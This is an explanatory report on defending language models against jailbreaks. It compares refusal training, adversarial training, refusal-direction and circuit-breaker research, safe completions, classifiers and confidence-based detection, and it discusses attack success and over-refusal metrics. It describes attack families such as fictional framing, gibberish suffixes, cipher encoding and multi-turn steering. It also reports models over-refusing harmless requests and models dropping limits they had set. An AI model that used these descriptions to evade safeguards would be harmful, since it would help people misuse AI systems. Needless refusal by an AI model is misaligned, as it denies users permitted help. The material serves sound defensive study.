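# Defending language models against jailbreak prompts: self-revision, internal signals and classifiers compared with refusal training

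## What a jailbreak is and where it can be stopped

A large language model is a program that answers a prompt by continuing the text one small piece at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to decline some requests, such as help with making weapons or breaking into computers, and usually add further checks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce output these safeguards are meant to prevent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, and the attacker in its tests controls only the prompt. Downloading a model and retraining it to drop its refusals also defeats the safeguards, but that is a different attack.

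People disagree about what a model's safeguards are meant to prevent. In June 2026 a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the hacker's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Pliny also released what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's text. Anthropic wrote in a July post on Fable 5's safeguards that it does not try to prevent such leaks. Anyone testing a defence has to decide beforehand which answers count as harmful, or people will dispute the results in the same way.

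### One request, from prompt to delivered answer

Suppose someone asks for instructions for making a nerve agent and presents the request as part of a story. The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then passes the tokens through a stack of layers, whose weights are billions of numbers set during training that stay the same for every request. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which change with the prompt. The activations are unlabeled, but they encode information about the token in its context, often including whether the subject is dangerous.

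At the top of the stack the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, higher for tokens that fit better as the next one. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, if the logits for the opening word are 4 for "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), 2 for "Sure" and 1 for "The", the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the fictional wrapping raises the logit of "Sure" to 5 and leaves the others unchanged, "Sure" becomes the most likely opening, at 72%.

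The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. This text is the draft answer. It can differ from the delivered answer, which is what reaches the user, because a filter can block the draft or the model can rewrite it. Many chat services stream their answers, showing each piece of text as the model produces it, so delivery begins before the draft is complete. These services must either run a check while the model is still generating the answer or make the user wait.

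### Where the defences act

Refusal training acts first, before any request arrives. It changes the model's weights so that the model declines harmful requests by itself. A classifier, which is a separate model that scores text for harm, can then check the prompt before the main model starts processing it. During the computation, a linear probe can take a weighted sum of the model's activations and treat a high total as a warning. A confidence signal uses the probabilities of the next tokens in a similar way.

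Output filtering can block an answer based on a classifier's score. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, which helps because an answer that uses code words defined in the prompt can look innocent on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier built at Anthropic that scores the prompt first and then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces them, so it works with streaming. The remaining option is to use the main model again. In self-examination it judges whether the prompt or its own draft is harmful, and in self-revision it rewrites the draft to remove the harmful content.

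| Defence | Acts on | What the builder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weights | Access to the weights, and retraining |
| Confidence signal | Next-token probabilities | Logits or probabilities from the running model |
| Linear probe | Activations | Access to the model's internals, and labelled examples to train the probe |
| Classifier on the prompt | Prompt | Text only, plus a second model |
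| Output filtering | Answer, with or without the prompt | Text only, plus a second model |
| Self-examination | Prompt or draft answer | Text only, plus another call to the main model |
| Self-revision | Draft answer | Text only, plus further calls and time to hold the answer back |

Researchers classify defences in slightly different ways. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts them into six stages along the path of the request: training, guarding the input, modifying the input, intervening during inference (the running of the model), refining the output and guarding the output. Modifying the input means changing the text around the request, for instance by adding safety instructions. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies collected up to May 2026, first divides defences by whether they detect an attack or mitigate it, and then by where they act. This division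 is more useful to a builder, because a detector only produces a score, and somebody still has to decide what the system does when the score is high. It can refuse, run a check that takes more compute, or use a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. Fable 5 uses a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the service tells the user that the request was blocked and passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

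The access a defence needs, shown in the right-hand column of the table, often determines whether it can be used at all, before robustness is considered. Hong and colleagues define black-box access as text in and text out, gray-box access as adding limited signals such as token probabilities, and white-box access as including the model's parameters and internals. Of the nine defences they tested, five run with black-box access and four need white-box access. A firm that rents a model over the internet is mostly limited to the black-box defences, while the model's developer can use any of the nine.

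Text-only defences are widely used in industry because they are modular, according to *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026). A company can add or replace one without changing the model. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) objects that, for the same reason, they leave the model's own safety alignment unchanged. How much this matters depends on who runs the model. The filter is always present on a company's own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter, leaving only the defences in the weights. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore tests open-weight models without any classifier around them.

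Developers who control the whole system rarely rely on just one defence. Anthropic protects Fable 5 with safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring for misuse that has already happened. Using several layers also helps because an earlier one can stop harm that a later one would catch too late. Hong and colleagues point out that a check on the output cannot undo an action the model has already taken with a software tool.

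### How to measure a defence

Four quantities do most of the work:

- attack success rate = attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer ÷ all attack attempts
- false positive rate = harmless requests that the defence flags ÷ all harmless requests
- flag rate = all requests that the defence flags ÷ all requests
- over-refusal rate = harmless requests that the system declines or blocks ÷ all harmless requests

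Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are jailbreak attempts and 900 are harmless. The model alone gives a harmful answer to 40 of the attempts and wrongly refuses 9 of the harmless requests. The system's owner then adds a classifier and blocks every request it flags. The classifier flags 90 of the attempts, including 34 of the 40 that would have succeeded. It also flags 18 harmless requests that the model would have answered.

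| System | Attack success rate | False positive rate | Flag rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40/100 = 40% | no flags | no flags | 9/900 = 1% |
| With the classifier | 6/100 = 6% | 18/900 = 2% | 108/1,000 = 10.8% | 27/900 = 3% |
| Blocks everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(Attacks make up a tenth of this traffic, far more than a real service would see, and the flag rate depends heavily on that share.)

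The false positive rate counts mistaken flags, while over-refusal counts people who were wrongly denied an answer. A model can refuse harmless requests that no classifier flagged, as with the 9 above, and a flag need not end in a refusal. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on a month of real traffic, a low-compute probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. They call that final figure the "flag rate", so it helps to check which flags a paper's rate includes.

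The bottom row of the table shows why attack success rate alone is a poor measure of a defence. A system that refuses everything gets a perfect zero or, in the words of Maple and colleagues, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Artificial Analysis therefore combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones of the same type, giving refusals the greater weight. The choice of harmless requests also matters, because a defence will seldom block a question that is obviously harmless. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. The lab now lists the set as saturated, so a good score on it is no longer very informative.

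Even without blanket refusal, a model can have a low attack success rate for reasons other than robustness. Many jailbreaks rewrite the request so heavily that a weaker model can't understand it. Hong and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same harmful requests before and after an attack rewrote them. On the models they ran locally, the attack turned a harmful answer into a harmless one in 20.3% of cases, against 4.2% for models behind a commercial interface. Some of those local models had failed to understand the rewritten request. Maple and colleagues found that three of their eight open-weight systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests, but could not tell whether the cause was robustness, confusion, a scoring error or a tendency to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

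It also helps to know how often models give unsafe answers without a jailbreak. In the same benchmark, the average share of unsafe answers was 11.08% for unmodified prompts and 18.65% under attack, so the second figure alone would considerably overstate the attacks' effect.

A judge, usually another language model, also has to decide which answers are harmful. Maple and colleagues found that their automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Hong and colleagues had identical answers judged again and found that the measured success rate changed with the description of the forbidden behaviour given to the judge. They conclude that an attack success rate describes a whole combination of model, attack, defence, prompt sample and judge. Two papers' figures for nominally the same defence are comparable only if all of these match.

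Finally, the rate is usually per attempt, and attackers can try again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, this chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance per attempt. This passes one half after about 50 attempts for GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 for Gemini 4 Neon. But attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than this.

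### Old attacks, adaptive attackers and universal jailbreaks

A fixed set of recorded attacks is easy to run and tests every defence in the same way. Maple and colleagues use such a set. They collect known techniques from published research and from practitioners, invent none of their own, and keep the exact prompts private so that developers cannot tune their systems to them. The weakness of this approach is that the prompts were written to beat other systems. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence it faces, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that attackers will develop new methods against defences that used to work.

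They replayed about 7,000 recorded exchanges to compare designs for a linear probe. To judge the finished system, they had people attack it live, in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. Replaying old attacks is a sensible way to choose between two versions of a defence, but it is weak evidence that the chosen version will withstand new attacks.

A single rate also doesn't show how many harmful questions one successful jailbreak works on. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most or all harmful questions in a domain. Universal jailbreaks are much more dangerous because serious harm usually takes several steps and the attacker needs help with each. Anthropic stated in June 2026 that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, so developers concentrate on preventing universal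 ones.

Whether a jailbreak counts as universal depends on the tester's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues gave their attackers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many marking criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. Nobody found an attack on the final system that drew harmful answers to all eight questions, so the paper reports no universal jailbreak. One attack succeeded on more than five. But the paper elsewhere defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that works consistently on a majority of the questions, and by that definition this attack looks universal.

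The distinction has had practical consequences. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor, arguing that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but there was no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks. The company has since drafted one, which grades a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body,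 was proposing a similar rating system.

Another way to grade a defence is by how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions, and the estimated costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were the most resistant, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Somebody may still pay that much, though. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

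## Training the model to refuse

Refusal training adds little computation to each answer because developers train the model in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic still add other safeguards to their trained models because trained refusals fail against some jailbreaks.

### From example refusals to adversarial prompts

A new language model has only learned to continue text, and it will continue a harmful request much as it continues anything else. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and where the prompt is harmful the good answer is a refusal. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss:

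loss = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the example answer. The lower the probability the model assigns to a token, the more that token adds to the loss.

Example answers don't tell the model how much worse the alternatives are, so developers follow them with preference training. People, or a language model following written rules, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict these choices:

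P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If a polite refusal scores 2 and a harmful answer scores 0, the formula gives an 88% chance that the judges will pick the refusal. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much from its starting point. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

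The outcome of refusal training depends on what the judges reward. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A model that had learned too much from the harmlessness comparisons became evasive on sensitive questions in general, so over-refusal has been a problem for about as long as refusal training has existed.

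Neither stage helps much against jailbreaks if all the harmful prompts in the training data are plain ones. In the earlier toy vocabulary, the refusal opening "I" has a probability of 84% for a plain request and 27% when a fictional story surrounds it. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of the correct token is p − 1, where p is that token's probability. For the plain request the slope is −0.16, so the model has little left to learn from it. For the disguised request it is −0.73, more than four times as steep, so the model can learn more from it. Developers therefore add jailbreak prompts to the training data with safe answers as the target, a method called adversarial training.

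Collected jailbreaks go out of date, so developers now have other models write new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names one such attacker, GPT-Red, and credits new robustness training for much of the model's resistance to jailbreaks. To check whether the model had only memorised the style of the attackers it trained against, OpenAI had a separate attacker, whose prompts were never used in training, write half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test. Astra refused at high rates on the test as a whole. It also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from the ones used in training.

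The comparison with earlier models on the fixed test is of limited value because the attackers were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI acknowledges this. The adaptive test provides better evidence. A model succeeds on it at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

Adversarial training has had a large measured effect on prompt injection, a related problem in which malicious instructions sit in a web page or document that the model reads. On OpenAI's indirect injection tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Jailbreaks are probably harder to train away because the user is the attacker, so the model has to judge the request itself and cannot rely on a conflict with what the user asked for.

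Training can also let a model vary its refusal boundary by user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can decline a broader range of dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This is sensible because a single fixed boundary has to suit both worried parents and determined attackers, but the approach depends on how accurately the company flags users.

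### Why trained refusals give way

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two general reasons why jailbreaks work. A model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text and its refusals from a far smaller set, so it can understand some requests that its safety training never covered. It also learns to follow instructions and be helpful, and a prompt can make those habits conflict with refusing. Two papers from 2024 then examined what safety training had changed inside the model.

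In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models. They measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at each position in harmful answers. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and small after that, so safety training had mostly changed how the models begin their answers.

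In a second experiment, the base version of Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave harmful answers to roughly two thirds of the test requests. When the researchers started its answers with the words "I cannot fulfill", the rate dropped to about one in twenty, although the model had no safety training. It completed the refusal because text that starts this way usually continues as a refusal. The same tendency works against safety when an answer starts by complying with a harmful request, because safety training has little influence on the later tokens.

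The paper's remedy was to train the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that it learns to recover. This roughly halved the success rate of one automated attack on Llama 2 and helped considerably against some others, but it did not stop every attack.

These measurements come from small models that answered without writing out a chain of thought first. Current models usually write one, and Fable 5.1 is only available in that mode. A model can then decide whether to refuse before it starts the visible answer. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for instance, trains a model to reason about written safety rules in its chain of thought. The 2024 finding is therefore a poor description of how a reasoning model decides whether to refuse, but it is still a good reason to test whether a model can stop halfway through a bad answer.

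In the other 2024 paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction, a fixed pattern in the activations, that largely controlled refusal. A weighted sum like a linear probe's measures how strongly a prompt produces this pattern. Suppressing the direction made the model answer most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

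Adding the direction made the model refuse, which shows that the direction causes refusals rather than merely accompanying them. This also explains why refusal training gives open-weight models little protection, since anyone who can change the activations can change whether the model refuses. Users who can only send text cannot change the activations directly, but some jailbreak prompts also reduced the signal along the direction, so at least some text-only attacks work through a similar mechanism.

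Tom Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), later found several directions that affect refusal independently of one another, as well as whole regions of activation space that affect it. The earlier account of a single direction was a good first approximation. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), found that a model's internal representation of harm differs from the one that triggers refusal. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely intact. This second result is more useful to builders because a model may fail to refuse a request even though its activations still mark the request as harmful, and a detector can look for that mark.

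### Circuit breakers

If refusal is superficial and leaves the model's ability to produce harmful content intact, one response is to disrupt that ability. Andy Zou and colleagues proposed this in 2024 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their method changes the activations that occur while the model is producing harmful content, so that they no longer lead to a usable answer. It doesn't train the model towards any particular refusal.

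The training uses one set of harmful texts and another set of ordinary ones. For each text the researchers compare the activations h_old of a frozen copy of the original model with the activations h_new of the model in training:

loss = a × max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) on harmful texts + b × ‖h_old − h_new‖ on ordinary texts

The cosine is 1 if the two activation patterns point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The first term pushes the model's activations on harmful material away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it. The second term penalises any change in the activations on ordinary material. During training the weight a falls and b rises, so the method first disrupts how the model processes harmful material and then concentrates on preserving everything else.

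A model trained with circuit breakers may begin to answer a harmful request and then lapse into incoherent text. The method is attractive because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Whatever the prompt, the model has to produce something like the harmful activations to write the harmful answer. In the paper's tests, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate by about 87% on a Mistral 7B model and 90% on Llama 3 8B, with very little loss on standard tests of ability.

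Most of those attacks were automated. Later in 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues tested several defended models, including ones with circuit breakers, against experienced human attackers in multi-turn conversations. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, they reported attack success rates above 70% against defences that had shown single-digit rates in automated single-turn tests. The early results for circuit breakers have held up less well than the idea of working on internal representations. Circuit breakers made attacks harder, but models remained vulnerable because the training only disrupts activations similar to those in its harmful examples.

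### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

Training a model to either answer or refuse suits requests that are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, but many requests are neither. A question about the electrical current that sets off a firework could come from a display technician or from someone building a bomb. The model has to guess the intent from the wording and then either answer in full or refuse, so an attacker who words the question innocently gets a full answer.

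In August 2025 Yuan Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed judging the answer instead, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a score s for safety and a score h for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = h × s

Suppose the firework question gets three candidate answers, with scores invented for illustration:

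| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures and a wiring plan | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General principles, and where technicians get training and the manufacturer's data | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness makes up for an unsafe answer. A bare refusal is safe but scores low. The model also gets credit for indirect help, such as explaining why it won't give the details and suggesting a safe alternative, so it can score higher than a bare refusal would even when the request is plainly malicious.

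The paper compared GPT-5, which had this training, with OpenAI's earlier o3, which was trained to refuse. Because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, the researchers also trained two models that differed only in which of these methods was used. The model with safe-completion training was more helpful, and it was safer on dual-use questions in particular. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful, since a model trained to leave out dangerous detail will usually leave out some of it even when it misjudges the request.

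OpenAI still uses the approach. The main measure in its tests of Astra is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions stay within policy, whether or not it refuses. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol in every category of a test that OpenAI built from difficult real conversations. It was also better at handling harmful requests safely and at helping with legitimate ones, and it added fewer judgmental caveats. OpenAI chose the conversations because existing models handled them badly, which gave a newer model an advantage. The improvement on legitimate requests is stronger evidence that Astra is better, because a model can't achieve it by refusing more.

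Safe completions are harder to judge than refusals because someone has to decide how much detail is too much. A judge can identify a refusal just by noticing that the model declined, but has to know the subject well enough to tell whether a partial answer is useful to an attacker.

### How XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal

Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote the 250 harmless prompts in *XSTest* (2023) by hand. The prompts include questions about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) and where to buy a can of coke. The unsafe counterpart to the coke question is about where to buy a gram. Other harmless prompts contain violent figures of speech, questions about historical events or requests for private facts about fictional characters.

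Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with Meta's original system prompt and 14% without it. GPT-4 refused about 6%. The researchers concluded that models like Llama 2 were reacting to words such as "kill" rather than to the meaning of the question. They included the unsafe prompts because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Current models rarely make such crude mistakes, so XSTest is now saturated. *OR-Bench* (2024), by Justin Cui and colleagues, is much larger and somewhat subtler. The researchers used language models to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones on the same subject, and other models to check that the results were harmless. A prompt in this style might ask how a pharmacist recognises a forged prescription. The benchmark has 80,000 such prompts in ten categories, including a harder subset of about a thousand, plus 600 harmful prompts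 as a control.

Across the models tested, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was close to 0.9. The Claude models of the time refused many prompts of both kinds, while Mistral's models refused few of either. In 2024, a low rate of harmful answers therefore mostly showed that a model refused often, and was weak evidence that it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

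Language models both wrote OR-Bench's prompts and classified them as harmless, so some of the "over-refusals" may be reasonable. Its hard subset consists of prompts that strong 2024 models refused, so it reflects those models' mistakes. Companies now mostly report results on private test sets, which are newer and harder to train for, but outsiders can't check them.

### Results for current models

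The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. The company tested harmful and harmless single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without classifiers or other production safeguards. An answer to a harmful prompt counts as harmless if it doesn't facilitate the requested harm, so both refusals and safe redirections pass. The company gave each model the prompts through the API, the interface for software developers, with no system prompt, and again with the system prompt of its consumer service, claude.ai.

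| Model | Harmless answers to harmful prompts, API | Same, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not offered | 0.03% | not offered |

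Through the API, Fable 5.1 has the worst result of the five models on harmful prompts and the best on harmless ones, which fits the trade-off that OR-Bench found. The other models' results don't fit it. Fable 5 gave fewer harmful answers than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 and also refused fewer harmless prompts. Newer training has evidently reduced the trade-off, although a single developer's models on a private test are weak evidence for a general claim.

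The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failures on harmful prompts from 5.33% to 0.47%, with no change to the weights. It also raised over-refusal in all four models that were tested both with and without it. A company that builds on the API without writing its own safety instructions therefore gets a less cautious model than the one the public uses.

Questions about illegal drugs accounted for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API. According to Anthropic, the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case, it declined to give a dose for injection and then described how to make an injection safer. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, and a drug counsellor might well approve of some of them, but the company says it deliberately grades strictly. Such partial answers are hard to judge, and a stricter or looser grader could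 move the 94.67% figure by a percentage point or more without any change in the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes a similar pattern. The model gave slightly more harmful answers than Opus 5, again mainly about illegal drugs, and rarely refused harmless requests. When working as an agent with software tools, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than the other models tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

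The single-prompt figures don't measure resistance to jailbreaks, because most of the harmful prompts in these tests are undisguised. Conversations in which a simulated user steers towards harm are harder for the model. On child safety, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.90% of single harmful prompts through the API, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of such conversations. The two tests use different criteria, so these results are only roughly comparable. In conversations about biological weapons, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 73%, compared with 94% for Fable 5.

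Anthropic's reviewers found in the transcripts that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes abandoned limits it had already set. It was also somewhat more willing than Mythos 5 to accept an academic or historical framing for a harmful request. The claude.ai system prompt also reduced these failures and brought the child-safety figure to 100%.

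## Detecting a jailbreak from the model's confidence

A jailbreak that gets past refusal training may still be detectable from the model's next-token probabilities. The model already computes these for every answer, so a detector that uses them can need very little extra computation.

### Why a jailbreak might leave a trace

In the earlier toy vocabulary, the fictional story made "Sure" the most likely opening, but the refusal opening kept a probability of 27%, so the top choice had a lower probability than the top choice for the plain request. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in a real model, Llama 2 7B, where the most likely first token of the answer tended to have a lower probability for jailbreak prompts than for ordinary ones.

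They suggest several possible reasons for the low confidence. Safety training may keep refusal tokens fairly probable even when the jailbreak works, as in the toy example. The attack text may draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. Or the prompt may be unlike the training data, which leaves the model without a clear continuation. Anyone building a detector needs to know which reason is right. If leftover refusal training lowers the confidence, then low confidence is evidence of an attack. But if unfamiliar text lowers it, a harmless prompt in an unusual format will look like an attack too.

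### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter applies the same idea to the prompt instead of the answer. The model gives each token of the prompt a probability based on the tokens before it, and the filter combines these probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here xᵢ is the i-th of the prompt's n tokens. If every token had a probability of one in fifty, the perplexity would be 50. Gibberish scores much higher than ordinary sentences, so the filter blocks prompts that score above a threshold.

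Chen and colleagues tested such a filter on six open-weight models and measured its AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate. AUC is the chance that the filter rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the filter tends to rate harmless prompts as more suspicious than attacks.

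The filter's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.99 against GCG, an automated attack that usually adds a string of gibberish to the request. It was about 0.5 against hand-written jailbreaks that set the user's instructions against the model's safety training, because people write these in ordinary language. It was below 0.03 against Cipher, which puts the request in code, because Cipher prompts follow a fixed template that makes their text more predictable than that of a harmless question. Reversing the filter would catch Cipher but miss GCG.

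### Free Jailbreak Detection

Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), the method that Chen and colleagues propose, uses the first token of the answer and has four steps:

1. Put a short affirmative instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", before the user's prompt.
2. Run the model on the combined text and take the logits for the first token of the answer.
3. Divide the logits by a temperature τ and turn them into probabilities: p(token i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).
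4. Compare the highest probability with a threshold. If it is lower, flag the prompt. Otherwise, let the model continue the answer.

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, which helps with models such as Llama 2 that are often almost certain of their first token whatever the prompt. It can also change which of two prompts gets the more confident answer. The researchers illustrate this with invented logits for a vocabulary of three tokens:

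| Prompt | Logits | Highest probability at τ = 1 | Highest probability at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 1 | 73% | 62% |
| B | 10, 8, 8 | 79% | 58% |

For prompt B at τ = 2, the logits become 5, 4 and 4, and the highest probability is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴ + e⁴), or 58%. Raising the temperature lowers B's highest probability more than A's because B has two fairly strong alternatives and A has only one. According to the researchers, jailbreaks tend to resemble B. A threshold of 60% at τ = 2 would flag B but not A, while at τ = 1 any threshold that flagged B would also flag A.

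The instruction contributes much more than the temperature. Against AutoDAN, an automated attack that writes readable prompts, the AUC on Llama 2 7B was 0.87 with neither, 0.89 with the temperature alone, 0.94 with the instruction alone and 0.96 with both. The wording of the instruction seems to matter less. "Let's think step by step" also reached 0.96, although it affirms nothing about the model. The researchers' explanation is that the instruction can influence the first token when the prompt is harmless, but a jailbreak prompt overrides that influence. An analysis of which parts of the input affected the first token on Vicuna 7B supported this.

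The full results against AutoDAN depend heavily on the model. Vicuna and Guanaco are open-weight chat models. Both AUC columns include temperature scaling.

| Model | AUC without the instruction | AUC of FJD | Attacks FJD flagged | Harmless prompts FJD flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 93% | 13% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.92 | 96% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.17 | 0.80 | 68% | 23% |
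| Vicuna 13B | 0.05 | 0.94 | 95% | 12% |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.71 | 0.89 | 82% | 19% |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 87% | 44% |

Jailbreaks don't always lower a model's confidence. Without the instruction, the two Vicuna models were more confident under attack than when answering harmless questions. This is probably because AutoDAN prompts can dictate how the answer should begin, and a model that complies assigns a high probability to its first word.

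The false positive rates are far too high for a public service to block requests on this signal alone. Even at 10%, the service would turn away 100,000 of every million harmless requests. On Llama 2 7B, FJD flagged 13% of harmless prompts in the AutoDAN test and 2% in the GCG test, which suggests that the researchers used a different threshold for each attack. A deployed detector needs one threshold that works for all attacks, because nobody knows in advance which one it will face.

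FJD adds little running time. A batch of harmless prompts took 394 seconds on Llama 2 without a defence and 396 seconds with FJD. A perplexity filter took 412 seconds, and SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each prompt, took 1,568. But before using FJD, the builder has to choose a temperature for each model using known attacks. The added instruction also changes the answers ordinary users get. In one automated comparison it raised the model's win rate from 9.4% to 19.6%, and in another it lowered the score slightly, from 0.5 to 0.4.

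The researchers also trained a version that replaces the written instruction with a learned one, a set of numbers in the form the model uses for tokens. On Vicuna 7B, this raised the AUC against AutoDAN from 0.80 to nearly 1, but the training set included AutoDAN prompts. The AUC against Cipher, which was not in the training set, rose from 0.86 to 0.93, and this smaller gain is a better guide to what a builder could expect from a new attack.

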